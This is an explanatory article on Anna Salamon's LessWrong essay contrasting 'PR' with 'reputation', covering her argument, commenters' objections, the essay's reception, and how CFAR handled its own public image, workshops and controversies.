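# Anna Salamon's "'PR' is corrosive; 'reputation' is not"

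## Salamon's argument: fixed standards versus other people's reactions

Anna Salamon published *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not*, a short essay, on the online forum LessWrong in February 2021. She argued that people and organizations who think about their "PR" (public relations) drift into confused and harmful choices, while those who guard their "reputation", "brand" or "honor" mostly don't.

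Salamon is president and a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. CFAR held about 60 workshops on reasoning between 2012 and early 2020 and began offering a revised program in 2025. It started as an offshoot of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Salamon worked at MIRI from 2008 to 2012 and later sat on its board. The "rationalist" community, which formed around the website LessWrong, is a loose network of people who try to reason more accurately, many of whom also worry about AI. Many LessWrong readers work for small organizations with unusual views, so how to talk to outsiders was a practical question for them.

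Salamon names no event that prompted the essay. Below the text, she links to two related pieces: *The Inner Ring*, C. S. Lewis's lecture on the longing to belong to exclusive circles, and Robert Rhinehart's "The New York Times".

### Two ways of deciding what to say

Someone who guards a reputation, in Salamon's sense, has a fixed standard and tries to be known for keeping it. Her first example is the Lannisters, a family in the television series *Game of Thrones* who live by the saying that a Lannister always pays his debts. They pay, and they make sure everyone knows it. Her other example is a gentleman of 1800 who fights a duel to defend his honor. Salamon counts his standard as fixed too, even though he probably couldn't have written it down, because it was a bundle of expectations that his society held but never spelled out.

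Salamon uses both examples to illustrate fixed standards, not to recommend them morally. Her distinction applies to an admirable standard, like paying debts, and to one that isn't, like dueling, because it only requires the standard to stay the same while a person decides what to do.

Managing PR, as she describes it, involves no such standard. It has two steps:

1. Model which words or actions might make "people" upset.
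2. Speak so as not to set that off.

Salamon puts "people" in quotation marks. She has in mind especially the media, and also what she calls "self-reinforcing miasma", roughly an atmosphere of disapproval that grows because everyone in it is reacting to everyone else. She thinks going by these reactions is "loopier" than keeping a standard, and more likely to make someone fear imaginary threats and to discourage them from communicating anything at all. It reminds her of George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language", on how political writers use vague language to avoid stating what they mean, and not of Strunk and White, the American style manual that tells writers to be plain and definite.

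Salamon doesn't explain why the fears would reinforce themselves, and she marks the claim about silence with "(I think?)". One plausible reason is that an unsaid sentence upsets nobody, so the speaker feels that the caution worked and never finds out whether the sentence would have caused trouble. And since the second step counts only upset, and not the value of telling people something, silence or vagueness will very often look like the best option. A standard such as "we pay our debts" is met once the debt is paid and people know it, whereas there is always one more person who might take offense.

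*The feeling of breaking an Overton window*, another post that Salamon published in 2021, describes a groundless fear. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme.) In late February 2020, she and her husband went to a grocery store at two in the morning and bought about $1,000 of mostly canned and dry goods. The cashier asked whether they were worried about "that virus". Salamon noticed herself looking for a way to hide or play down what she believed. She couldn't find a reason for the impulse, which made no sense as a way to protect the cashier or to protect herself from the cashier. She forced herself to say yes. The cashier was curious, said that several other customers had been stocking up too, and added that she would probably prepare as well. Salamon does not connect the episode with PR in that post, and it is one person's memory of one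 conversation, but it shows the first step of the procedure happening automatically with an audience that posed no threat.

In the comments on *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not*, a reader suggested that polls could settle most disagreements about what makes good PR. Salamon mostly disagreed. She answered that the crowd in a scandal keeps shifting, so a poll of people's settled standards won't predict what it does next. By contrast, she said, if a company wants to be known for solid products that don't break, or as a reliable fact-checker, its staff can argue about whether a decision serves that reputation and reach an answer.

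The same contrast explains why Salamon treats PR consultants as a symptom. She observes that people who think about PR imagine a strange outside expertise and feel they must nervously heed whoever has it, while those who think about their honor can know or choose the standard directly, which leaves them free to say something. In the comments she more cynically suggested that clients hire consultants partly so they can say afterwards that they consulted an expert, and so avoid being shunned if things go badly. The use of consultants is fairly weak evidence for the contrast, because people hire lawyers too, and the law is about as fixed a standard as anyone has. It matters more whether clients are asking how to keep a standard or what they are allowed to think out loud.

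Salamon admitted she wasn't sure why everyone attends to PR. From introspection and her experience in small and medium-sized organizations, she guessed that people absorb it as received morality, like not driving drunk or getting a college degree, and not because they have seen it work. She said she had not noticed herself or others making worse decisions when they attended to reputation instead. This is testimony from someone already convinced, with no comparison group, and the essay offers no stronger evidence. Its central claim is a prediction that safeguarding a reputation "will basically go fine".

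### Being seen to keep the standard

Guarding a reputation, as Salamon uses the word, involves appearances as well as inner virtue. She writes that the Lannisters take pains to keep a standard "and to be known to adhere to that standard", and the duellist defends his visible adherence. A person who kept every promise in secret and didn't care whether anyone found out might be admirable, but would not be guarding a reputation in this sense.

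Rob Bensinger, one of the commenters, distinguished three aims that the discussion had conflated: having a particular virtue, convincing others that one has it, and getting others to approve of one. He took Salamon to be contrasting the second aim with the third, both of which concern what other people think. He suggested that the wish to be known for a specific virtue is harder to corrupt because it has more content. For example, a firm has more reason to make durable products if it wants customers to believe its products last than if it only wants them to feel warmly toward it.

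### The advice and its limits

Salamon suggests a change of wording that is easy to try. People who catch themselves trying to "navigate PR", for themselves or for an organization, can try to think and speak instead about defending their honor, reputation or good name, and see whether everybody feels "a bit clearer, freer".

Salamon indicated in the comments on her post that she does not recommend ignoring PR risks altogether, though some readers have since thought she does. A commenter objected that it is often important not to anger the wrong people, and asked what she was advising. Salamon replied that one should treat the concept of PR like a "skilled but incredibly sleazy used car salesman". Sometimes there is no other practical way to get a car, so one deals with him while watching closely for what he slips into one's beliefs. She also compared using the concept to borrowing an idea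 from Scientology to work on a personal psychological problem.

In the reply, Salamon also recommended first replacing "PR concerns" with "reputational concerns" in conversation and seeing how far that goes. She expected this to deliver most of what people hope to get from PR, plus some things PR can't give, such as longer-term freedom and the ability to think. She wasn't telling people never to care about the rest, but she warned that they may have been persuaded to overrate it.

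Salamon has applied the same view to communities on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. She hopes for a movement whose members look after the parts of their reputation that matter to them and do not "worry about PR as such". In another comment, she roughly estimated that more money and more followers are worth something, but less than community members' ability to think honestly and speak openly with each other. She did not claim this was obvious, and she invited readers to work through the estimates with her.

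### An invented example

Suppose a nonprofit spent $600,000 over two years running a reading program in 40 schools. In March its own evaluation found that the pupils read no better than similar pupils elsewhere. In April it mailed donors an appeal that still called the program promising. In June it shut the program down. In July a reporter calls to ask what happened.

A director who follows the PR procedure starts by thinking about who might get upset. Donors will dislike the word "failed". The schools will dislike any hint that teachers used the materials badly. A blogger who thinks all charities are wasteful would love the $600,000 figure. So the director drafts "mixed results", then worries that someone has seen the evaluation and will call this a lie. The next attempt, "we learned a great deal", sounds evasive. By evening the director has a statement about being proud of the partnership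 and committed to children's literacy. Nothing in it is false, but the reporter learns nothing from it.

Now suppose the nonprofit has told its donors for years that it reports its results, good or bad. A director who starts from that commitment has a shorter but less pleasant job. The director writes to the people who received the April letter, attaches the evaluation, and tells them that the program cost $600,000 and did not improve reading. The director also says that the April letter should not have gone out in that form, because the results were already in.

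The two answers differ most over the letter. The director following the PR procedure has every reason to leave it out unless the reporter already has a copy. In that case, a competent consultant would probably recommend confessing at once, and the two directors' statements might be almost identical. But only the director following the PR procedure would have based the decision to confess on what the reporter knew.

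The two directors agree on much of the rest. Both return the call, check the figures, keep the children's names out of it, and avoid making jokes. The second director may also spend ten minutes considering whether a clumsy phrase would look dreadful as a headline, and change it if the new wording is just as true. Salamon leaves room for this attention to appearances, which does little harm once the content is settled.

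The example admittedly favors Salamon's argument, since the nonprofit already had a standard that covered the case. A director without one would have to choose a standard while the reporter was on the line, and would be tempted to invent a rule against discussing closed programs and claim it was long-standing.

### How LessWrong received it

The post drew 95 comments, and LessWrong's moderators "curated" it, meaning they recommended it to the whole readership. The moderator who curated it thought that a focus on PR distorts thinking and clear communication, and that this problem is fairly widespread. PR makes people anxious, the moderator wrote, and they start playing odd social games instead of talking directly about reality. The moderator thought Salamon's substitution might help these people and that several of the comments seemed worth building on, and also resolved to try defending "the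 honor of LessWrong".

The essay did well again in the site's review of posts from 2021. Readers nominated 452 posts, 149 of them received at least one written review, and 238 people voted, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023). Salamon's essay came second, behind Mark Xu's "Strong Evidence is Common". In *Prizes for the 2021 Review* (2023), the organizer described those two as strong outliers above the rest and gave each an $800 prize, using a score that tripled the weight of votes from well-established users. This is good evidence that LessWrong's regulars valued the essay, but it doesn't show whether the essay changed what they did. One reviewer accepted the distinction but asked whether anyone had concretely used it, and doubted that "honor" and "PR" were the best names for its two sides.

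Akash, who reviewed *"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not* in January 2023, first read it in 2022 and had returned to it at least twice, mostly when he noticed himself worrying about social status. He was relieved to see a problem of his described by someone his community regarded as wise, and conceded that this was "sort of ironic". He complained that individuals may not recognize themselves in the term "PR" because it sounds like something that happens to organizations. He also complained that Salamon gave few methods for cultivating the habit she recommends, and no stories of using it herself.

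So Akash wrote the missing part in *"Status" can be corrosive; here's how I handle it* (2023), and told readers to start with Salamon. He does not think worrying about status is always a mistake, since learning that a respected colleague has a poor opinion of you can show you where to improve. But he wants the worry to go into better thinking and actions, and much less into tone and "vibes". When he worries too much, he asks what particular people he admires would think, rather than what "the community" would think, and makes sure that one or two of them usually disagree with him. He also imagines Rob Bensinger asking him what he actually believes and how to communicate it accurately.

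Another of Akash's imagined advisers is Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Akash quotes a real comment from 2021, in which Habryka recalled growing anxious and averse to risk while he thought of himself as an effective altruist. It took at least two years of distancing himself before he felt able to have novel ideas again. Salamon attributes this kind of damage to PR. But Habryka remembered people angrily accusing him of harming "the reputation of the movement", so the damage occurred even though people were already using the word she recommends.

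## Objections: what counts as reputation, and who can afford to ignore PR

Several commenters on *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* thought "reputation" was an odd name for the healthy alternative to PR. One was confused that Salamon treated "reputation", "honor" and "brand" as equivalents. This commenter thought reputation and brand, like PR, were about what others think of you, and only honor was about what you think of yourself.

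### Process, conscience and approval

Duncan Sabien, a former CFAR instructor who worked at MIRI when the post appeared, liked the distinction but drew it differently. Someone doing PR, he wrote, hopes for a particular outcome, that people will think and speak well of them. Someone trying to be honorable follows a process they expect to lead to good results, and tends to gain social standing as a side effect. He compared this to the difference between following diplomatic procedure and doing whatever it takes to offend nobody. A diplomat can complete the procedure, but the effort to offend nobody has no end and is "sort of infinitely vulnerable".

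Part of Sabien's worry is Goodhart's law, the observation that once people aim at a measure, they find ways to raise it without improving what it was meant to measure. He also mentions muggings and extortion. If a charity will do anything to avoid a complaint, whoever is readiest to complain sets its policy, and a hundred contented donors have no influence because they aren't threatening anything. So aiming at approval lets the least reasonable listener control what a person does. This argument isn't in Salamon's essay, and it is probably the best reason anyone in the discussion gave for expecting PR to go badly.

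Sabien said he wasn't sure he was describing the same thing as Salamon, and Rob Bensinger's three aims suggest that he wasn't. Both advise against seeking approval, but Salamon recommends convincing others that one has a virtue, while Sabien recommends actually having it. Bensinger thought the word "honor" made this difference easy to miss, because people confuse being honorable with defending their honor.

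The difference matters when nobody is watching. Suppose the reading nonprofit's staff discover a serious mistake in an old evaluation that no outsider will ever check. Sabien's director corrects it because that is the process, while a director who only wants to be known for reporting results honestly has less reason to. The difference also matters when the audience is wrong. One commenter brought up Ignaz Semmelweis, whom Vienna's medical establishment ridiculed for introducing hand hygiene in obstetrics. On Sabien's account, Semmelweis had already done what honor required, while on Salamon's he still had a good name to defend.

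Other readers preferred a standard that doesn't depend on what others think. They quoted novelist Lois McMaster Bujold's character Aral Vorkosigan, who defines honor as "what you know about yourself" and advises guarding it while letting your reputation fall where it will. One of them thought this contrast between internal and external standards was more important than Salamon's contrast between fixed standards and predicted reactions. *Notes on Honor*, another LessWrong post, also says that honor keeps people acting honorably even when nobody is watching.

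This attractive ideal isn't Salamon's. Yoav Ravid first read her as praising people who keep their honor in private. After a short exchange, he decided that this was "not exactly" what the post was about, and that "integrity" might be the word for it. Vorkosigan advises people to stop guarding one of the things Salamon says to guard.

Bensinger also worried that his own scheme was too neat, since American PR culture in 2021 had fixed standards too, at least at any given moment. He suspected that the attitude toward the standards had changed, because people once saw protecting their good name as part of being good, whereas nobody thinks doing PR is virtuous. He guessed that this gave people too much freedom, since it is easier to rationalize an arbitrary action as practical than as virtuous. If so, Salamon's change of wording could help for a reason she doesn't give: "Is this honorable?" is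 harder to answer with a rationalization than "Is this good PR?" Bensinger was speculating, and nobody in the thread offered historical evidence to test his idea.

### Do standards hold still?

The most thorough objection came from a commenter who called the distinction "largely illusory". The commenter argued that standards lie on a continuum, with PR and brand at the flimsy end and contract law and promise-keeping at the solid end, and that all of them depend on society not changing its mind about what they mean.

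The commenter imagined a board that spends a day working out what "being honorable" means for its organization. A year later, the commenter argued, the same people would give a different answer, even with the old one in front of them. Within a few years, the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements had each changed what Americans considered proper conduct. The commenter thought these changes were improvements on the whole, but an organization couldn't have predicted them, and its past behavior wouldn't meet the new standards.

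An organization could respond by sticking to its best current idea of honorable conduct. The commenter saw two problems with this. First, once the organization is too big for its founders to brief everyone personally, staff will revise their views in different directions and soon hold several different ideas of honor. Second, the organization can apologize for anything egregious in its past, but it doesn't have time to recheck every judgment call, so it tacitly declares the rest good enough without having checked. A customer planning a protest or a middle manager considering a leak can challenge that claim. To protect itself, the organization has to work out who might turn on it and why, which means doing PR again.

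Standards of honor can change, as they did for dueling. *Notes on Honor* reports that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *The Honor Code*, traces the end of practices such as slavery, foot-binding and dueling to changing definitions of honor. So the code that Salamon's gentleman of 1800 defended later became disreputable, but he only needed to know what his society expected at the time.

The objection is also weaker against narrower standards. "We act honorably" could mean almost anything after a turbulent year, but "we publish our evaluations, good or bad" would not have needed rewording during #MeToo. Narrow standards don't cover much, though. A promise to publish evaluations doesn't help a director whose deputy has just said something appalling at a conference.

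The commenter who wanted to settle arguments about PR with polls thought honor would divide organizations more than PR does. People disagree about what is honorable because they hold different moral principles, and some of those disagreements may never end. The commenter therefore expected organizations' attention to PR to be fairly stable, and honor to be "a fragile and precious thing".

Salamon doubted that polls could keep up with a scandal. She conceded that honor might be harder to agree on than PR, but not that a reputation for something specific would be. If disagreements about PR were easy to resolve, she added, people wouldn't be so spooked by it. She contrasted scandals with ordinary ethical questions, where asking a friend or two is usually enough to remind you of the standards. She also said her thoughts weren't coherent enough for a short comment, and took that as a bad sign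 about her own models.

Each of them seems right about a different part of PR. A company can learn from a poll that most people dislike a slogan, but not which of 40 disliked slogans will cause an uproar.

The commenter who proposed polls also quoted a passage from *Glass Jaw*, by the crisis consultant Eric Dezenhall, as a counterpoint to the idea that PR comes easily to organizations. In hundreds of meetings and calls with large organizations under attack, Dezenhall says, the prevailing theme was "JUST MAKE IT STOP". He argues that companies give in because no individual employee gains by fighting for the institution. One client suspected his internal rivals of nudging him into the spotlight so that he would take the blame.

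Dezenhall sells help with this problem, so he has some reason to exaggerate it. But if he is even partly right, it is a problem for Salamon too, because an organization can have an excellent standard that nobody in the room has any interest in defending. Another reader concluded, more bleakly, that in a company with several layers of middle management, a manager who has goals other than power looks untrustworthy to the other managers.

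Some commenters also doubted whether an organization can have honor at all. One argued that people can show that they live by certain values because pretending is usually difficult or burdensome for a human being. Tomáš Gavenčiak expected virtues from a person, but rules and possibly a culture from an institution. This matters less for Salamon's narrower standards, such as paying debts, which an institution can meet by following a rule.

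### Who is listening

One commenter wrote that PR is about managing how an antagonist could distort your words and actions. Honor, the commenter added, only means something if you imagine a community that cares about it and judges it with integrity, so appealing to honor assumes "a level of charity and sophistication" in the audience. A second commenter answered that this already assumes you are doing PR, because integrity means keeping your principles even when they don't appeal to people. A third thought this could easily fail, and that the worst version is a belief that the world must eventually reward you for doing right, even if nobody in it cares about that kind of right.

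The second commenter is right about integrity, but Salamon predicted that guarding a reputation would "basically go fine", and whether it does depends partly on who is judging. A later commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who liked her essay, defined reputation as how you come across to people who deal with you in good faith. That definition makes her prediction easier to believe, but it leaves out people who act in bad faith and can still harm you. The same commenter thought attending to PR risks was sometimes a necessary evil, and noted that a candidate for office has more to lose from them than a niche organization that rarely addresses the public.

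Another participant in the 2021 discussion observed that not all critics of a principle are antagonists. Some do want to destroy it, and the participant said the only way to stand up to them is to reject their position. But others value something that depends on the principle and haven't seen the connection. Some quietly agree but are surrounded by people who would punish them for saying so, and some agree but feel no urgency. Each group needs to hear something different, so a speaker who wants to reach them has to think about how they will react. This is close to the first step of the PR procedure, except that the purpose is to persuade people rather than to avoid upsetting them.

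The commenter who called the distinction illusory also asked who was in a position to follow Vorkosigan's advice. Vorkosigan was regent of three planets and had an army, a navy, a family fortune and the loyalty of everyone important in the government. Other people depend on someone's good opinion. The commenter suggested ways to escape this dependence, from tenure and independent wealth to seceding, taking over the world and becoming god.

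This is a good reply to Bujold's character but a weaker one to Salamon, who never told anyone to let their reputation fall. It does apply to her when keeping a standard would threaten survival, as it would for a small nonprofit whose only large funder can't stand bad news. A commenter asked whether you could blame a person for championing PR in a world where everyone sacrifices honor for it. Sabien said no, but denied that the world is like that. Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, mentioned a version that is much harder to dismiss: all humans sacrifice honor for PR "when the stakes are sufficiently high". If that is true, people with savings and secure jobs can hold out longer against that pressure.

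### The profession's reply

A commenter set out to "defend the honour" of public relations, having earned a postgraduate diploma in the field and belonged to the UK's Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR) for several years. The CIPR has nearly 11,000 members and is the only professional body for PR with a royal charter, according to Leeds University Business School's *Masters programme recognised by Chartered Institute of Public Relations*.

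The CIPR defines public relations as being about reputation, which it attributes to what an organization does and says and what others say about it. It describes the work as a planned and sustained effort to maintain goodwill and mutual understanding between an organization and its publics. The practitioner acknowledged that most people use "PR" more narrowly, for media relations, crisis work or underhand ways of shaping opinion, and said this is why most people in the field call themselves communications professionals.

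A reader named Ryan suggested, admittedly oversimplifying, that the CIPR's view was that PR and reputation should be the same thing. The practitioner didn't quite agree, describing reputation as an asset and PR as the work of increasing its value. When Ryan asked how many organizations work this way, the practitioner had no data but guessed that larger ones were more likely to use such a framework.

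The CIPR's definition doesn't refute Salamon, because she uses "PR" for a particular procedure and not for everything the profession does. The definition begins with what an organization does, which she would presumably like. But it also includes the aims of earning support and influencing opinion, which an organization can pursue without any fixed standard. Nobody in the exchange had figures on whether practitioners mostly help clients keep standards or mostly help them avoid upsetting people.

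The reply does show how much Salamon's definition leaves out. One commenter remarked that she treats PR mostly as avoiding bad reactions, which is "just one side of the coin". Another argued that much of PR is explaining accurately what an organization is trying to do. People who misunderstand its plans may fear them and respond with hostility, which a clearer explanation could have prevented without hiding anything.

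### Honor's record

One commenter had mixed feelings about the essay because people have used honor to justify terrible things, including a great deal of violence. The commenter thought that Salamon probably meant something specific by the word, but that telling most people to maximize honor instead of doing PR could go quite poorly.

Longabaugh's philosophy dissertation, *An Inquiry into Honor* (2025), lists honor's historical ties to violence, social hierarchies, oppressive ideologies and "a base desire for public approval". The last of these is awkward for anyone who offers honor as a cure for approval-seeking.

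In the best-known research, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen described a culture of honor in the American South. The Ethics Centre's *The dark side of honour* quotes their explanation of why insults matter so much in such a culture. An insult implies that the target is weak enough to bully, and since "a reputation for strength is of the essence", the target must force a retraction or punish the offender, even with death. *Book Review*, a LessWrong post about the book *Why Honor Matters*, summarizes the research as showing that Southerners kill each other over insults more often than other Americans do. The post also says that people in honor cultures tend to have a sense of purpose, courage, solidarity and hospitality.

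A Southerner who answers every insult is visibly keeping a fixed social standard, so he fits Salamon's definition as well as the Lannisters do. But he also has the weakness Sabien found in PR, because anyone can start a fight with him by insulting him. A fixed standard protects people from the least reasonable listener only if keeping it doesn't depend on what that listener does, which is true of paying debts but not of answering every insult.

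The objection does not refute Salamon's distinction, but it is a serious problem for her prediction that guarding honor will go fine. The prediction needs some limit on which standards count. Salamon at least began to set one in a later comment, where she wrote that she wanted a movement whose members act on "principles worth defending".

### When silence is right

Salamon objects that PR tends to stop people from communicating. The commenter who worried about violence replied that for many people, in many important situations, saying nothing is a really good idea. The commenter gave the examples of prisoners who fail to use their right not to incriminate themselves, and of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, who had arguably damaged themselves on Twitter. The commenter conceded that many PR professionals are bad at their jobs, but said that good ones often just advise clients not to say "really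 stupid stuff", and that many clients need to hear it.

The prisoner is a weak example, since a lawyer can explain that advice without mentioning what anyone will think of the client. The tweets are a better example, because a person who has broken no promise and violated no standard can still lose a great deal through one careless joke. Another commenter pointed to Holden Karnofsky, an influential figure in effective altruist philanthropy. His essay on public discourse supports Salamon's claim that PR concerns push people toward saying less, but he seemed to have quite good reasons for saying less.

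Salamon had already conceded that attention to reputation would deliver most but not all of what people want from PR. The dispute is therefore about how much it would leave out, and the evidence is anecdotal. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant described a person with "enormous cultural influence" who was interested in rationalism until a researcher at Google associated the movement with the alt-right, and who then looked no further. The participant thought the association was wrong and blamed the movement's lack of control over how others described it. The story is secondhand and names nobody, but it describes a real kind of loss, in which the rationalists broke no standard and may never have had the chance to reply.

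Another participant in a later discussion insisted that good PR doesn't require lying, because honesty is different from frankness. An opponent answered that PR still requires a filter between what you think is true and what you say. The defender of PR replied that only public and official statements need the filter, and that members can say what they like in private. Salamon fears that people who practice caution in public will begin to think cautiously too. Neither side had measured whether that happens. One later reviewer of *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* thought PR probably makes many people fear imagined threats, but would offer this to readers as a hypothesis to consider about themselves.

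### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions:

1. Can an organization hold a stable standard? Salamon thinks it can if the standard is specific, like making products that don't break. Her critics expect staff to disagree about it and society to revise it.
2. Does the audience that matters judge fairly? A good name is worth more among customers who check whether the products last than among opponents looking for a damaging quotation.
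3. How much does an organization lose by neglecting what reputation doesn't cover? Salamon suspects that people overrate this loss. It could still be large for a political candidate, or for anyone who depends on a single nervous funder.

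## How CFAR, LessWrong and MIRI handle their public image

CFAR, which Salamon runs, is one test of her argument, and its record is mixed. It sometimes told outsiders things that were likely to lose it support. By her own later account, it also withheld information so that people couldn't criticize its plans.

### CFAR's turn toward AI safety

For its first four years, CFAR was "cause-neutral", meaning it taught reasoning without favoring any use for it. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) announced on December 3 that CFAR would concentrate on people working to protect humanity from extinction, especially from AI. She wrote that CFAR had to "find a way to be intelligible" and described the post as the first of several meant to make the organization's new form visible to outsiders.

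The announcement included a standard of conduct. CFAR thought its own views on AI strategy were right, Salamon wrote, and was tempted to get everybody else to adopt them, but it would force itself not to. It would spread general thinking skills instead, because nobody yet had opinions about AI safety that were worth copying. She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of how accurate someone's forecasts are. (A commenter pointed out that better forecasters have lower Brier scores.)

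According to a footnote, "we believe" in the announcement means that CFAR would plan as though a claim were true, while its employees believed whatever the evidence led them to. Salamon compared this to CFAR promising someone a T-shirt, which is not a promise from each employee. This partly answers the critics who later doubted that an organization can have honor, since a commitment can bind an organization even when its staff disagree about many things.

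Some readers disliked the announcement. One expected to stop making modest annual donations, and feared that CFAR would be tempted to teach only the methods of reasoning that support worrying about AI. Another was uncomfortable being associated with AI safety because of its image problem. A director who only wanted to avoid upsetting these people would have kept the old mission. But Salamon (2025) says in a fundraising post, *What’s going on at CFAR?*, that a large majority of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from donors concerned about AI. The announcement may therefore have pleased more of CFAR's funders than it put off, and it doesn't show how much that influenced the decision.

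CFAR struggled to explain its mission clearly. A reader of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)*, from the same month, thought the statement's jargon would put off some of the people CFAR wanted to attract. In *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, a discussion page started by Zolayvar (2016), Salamon summed up the intended mission as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". She admitted that she hadn't figured out how to say this clearly, and asked for help. This was four years before her essay on PR, so what CFAR did may resemble the essay's advice but can't have followed from it.

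### What CFAR held back

In the fundraising post, Salamon writes that she used to try to claim that CFAR was run in the best or most rational way. When someone argued in public that a different plan would be better, she thought she had to change the plan, refute the critic, or arrange things so that people like that wouldn't say such things next time, for example by "withholding information about our workings". She writes that between 2014 and 2020 she would "freak out" whenever a serious public discussion cast doubt on CFAR. She needed the staff's morale, and believed many of them would lose it if even a small, vocal minority said CFAR was doing things wrong.

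This is very close to PR in Salamon's sense, although she doesn't call it that in the passage. She was predicting which statements would cause trouble and controlling information to prevent them. Akash complained that her essay had no stories of her own. This is a good one, but it came almost five years later.

It doesn't fit the essay perfectly, though. She most feared the reaction of her own employees, not of journalists. And the problem began with something that looks a lot like a reputation. CFAR wanted to be known for doing things in the most rational way, a standard so broad that almost any good criticism is evidence of having broken it. A family known for paying its debts can admit that its castle is badly designed, but an organization known for always choosing the best plan can admit very little, so it has a strong reason to hide its plans. Guarding that kind of reputation therefore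 leads back to PR.

CFAR did publish some of its failures during those years. In 2019 it posted an account on its website of its mistakes in dealing with a man in its community. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Salamon defended one part of CFAR's conduct, saying several staff members had stepped in when the matter involved a minor at a camp. But she agreed that there had been many bad mistakes before, during and after that episode, and said CFAR had stopped running programs for minors. She added that adults shouldn't expect CFAR to vet its environment particularly carefully or reliably. That warning is useful to prospective guests and unlikely to attract them. CFAR's motive for publishing the 2019 account is less clear, since an organization that expects other people to tell a story has a PR reason to tell it first.

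### The return of the workshops

CFAR resumed its main workshops in November 2025, after a long break. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (Salamon, 2025) announced them in September and listed people who probably shouldn't come. The list included anyone with a history of mania or psychosis, because there was some evidence that workshops like these could trigger an episode, and people who hate being told how to think by others who don't understand them. "We try not to be blindly full of ourselves," Salamon wrote, "but we don't always succeed."

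Salamon also asked people to call the organization "a" Center for Applied Rationality instead of "the", to make clear that it wasn't trying to be the one official home of rationality. Readers found this awkward. One who had tried it predicted blank stares whenever he considered saying it in conversation. Salamon then asked people to do so only when it was easy.

Duncan Sabien, who had written CFAR's handbook, posted a much more serious objection, saying he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending. He wrote that he had directly observed certain staff members not reliably putting participants' interests first, and sometimes having agendas that they often didn't make explicit. He thought that for more than 95% of participants this had not been a problem. He wouldn't give details, partly to avoid needless damage to the community, and asked readers to weigh the warning by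 how much they trusted his judgment in general.

So Sabien was relying on his reputation, and another commenter argued that this wasn't enough. Specific observations would let readers judge for themselves and let CFAR respond to particular points. Without them, the commenter said, an "unanswerable miasma" would hang over the organization. Salamon also uses the word "miasma", for the disapproval that PR-minded people fear. Sabien replied that he was being as specific as his constraints allowed.

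Salamon disputed the central charge. She said she had felt a duty of care toward participants and still did, and that she generally told people when she had an agenda relevant to them, such as recruiting for AI safety. But she volunteered that she had harmed people, mostly not ordinary workshop guests, by trying to engage with parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. She also suspected that past workshops had subtly damaged a number of people's skills and outlook, and expected some of that to happen again. These admissions are hard to explain as an attempt to calm readers down, but they don't show that she was right about the charge she denied, which outsiders can't settle from two people's general descriptions.

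Another reader asked why rationalist activities seemed to cause psychosis. Salamon replied that about 1,800 people had attended events of four and a half days or longer, and that she knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or shortly after these events. She knew of one more among people who had signed up but not yet attended. She didn't say how many people were in that second group, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the workshops raise the risk.

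She then asked the reader to continue the discussion elsewhere, because she didn't want it to "take up all the attention" under her announcement. This is the clearest case in the thread of her acting on how she expected people to react. But she was open about it, and she had already answered the question and offered to link to the new discussion.

The fundraising post, published after the November workshop, repeats Sabien's objection for potential donors and names him. Salamon's reasons are that this is more honest to donors, makes room for shy people with doubts, and lets her "show off" that CFAR can now do something people disagree with. Her essay allows her to combine a standard of honesty, as in the first reason, with an open concern for appearances, as in the third.

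Salamon also disclosed that CFAR was considering bringing back Michael "Valentine" Smith, a co-founder. Seven years earlier, CFAR had said publicly that he would have no further staff or volunteer roles. Since CFAR had announced that decision, she thought it should be equally public about reconsidering it. She called a fundraiser an "honorable place" to share plans that some people may object to, because they can easily decline to donate. She was clearly following a standard here, since she could have rehired him first and explained later if anyone noticed.

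Salamon doesn't credit this openness to replacing "PR" with "reputation". She thinks morale is steadier partly because CFAR now presents itself as a particular experiment its staff want to run, and no longer as the objectively best way of doing things. The instructors also work very part-time, so most don't depend on CFAR for their income or sense of purpose. This supports the critics who said independence makes candor easier. CFAR gained some of that independence by changing its instructors' working hours.

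By then journalists had also connected CFAR with the Zizians, a splinter group of the rationalist movement. People associated with the group protested at a CFAR event in 2019, and by January 2025 others had been identified as suspects or persons of interest in four killings. In the fundraising post, Salamon warns that guests who get used to deferring to instructors about what to do with their minds may later defer to people running "more obviously unhealthy cults". She says she speaks from experience but names no group. She gives this as a reason to teach differently, and it is unclear whether the news coverage influenced her.

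CFAR wrote in its note on the *November 2025 workshop pilot program* that the first workshop "went quite well". After a second, Kingsley and pregreene's *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* announced a third for autumn 2026. So publishing its critics' objections did not immediately force CFAR to close. Salamon had said she would close it if it couldn't cover its costs under the new approach.

### Salamon's own uses of the idea

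Salamon's essay came up again in October 2021, when she held a public conversation with Geoff Anders of Leverage Research, another organization with ties to the rationalist community. The transcript, posted on LessWrong on November 8, links to *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not*. This shows that the distinction was still in use eight months after the essay, though not that it changed how Salamon or Anders spoke.

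Salamon's wish for a community that doesn't "worry about PR as such" comes from a comment she wrote on June 18, 2024, during an angry argument over *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*. The post, by a pseudonymous attendee, objected to the guests at a conference on prediction markets, held at a venue owned by Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong. The attendee counted eight special guests associated with eugenics or theories of racial differences, and wanted effective altruism to keep more distance from the rationalists. Salamon wrote that the thread made her feel she should "cower in fear and try to avoid social attack", and that she hoped people wouldn't do that.

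One reply illustrates Salamon's worry about PR better than her essay does. A volunteer at the conference wrote that associating with scientific racists turned away the "bright, kind, ambitious people" the movement needed. After someone criticized the comment, the volunteer added a note endorsing the criticism. To persuade readers, the volunteer had predicted what they would accept, and so had written about recruitment instead of stating a stronger belief, that scientific racism is factually and morally wrong.

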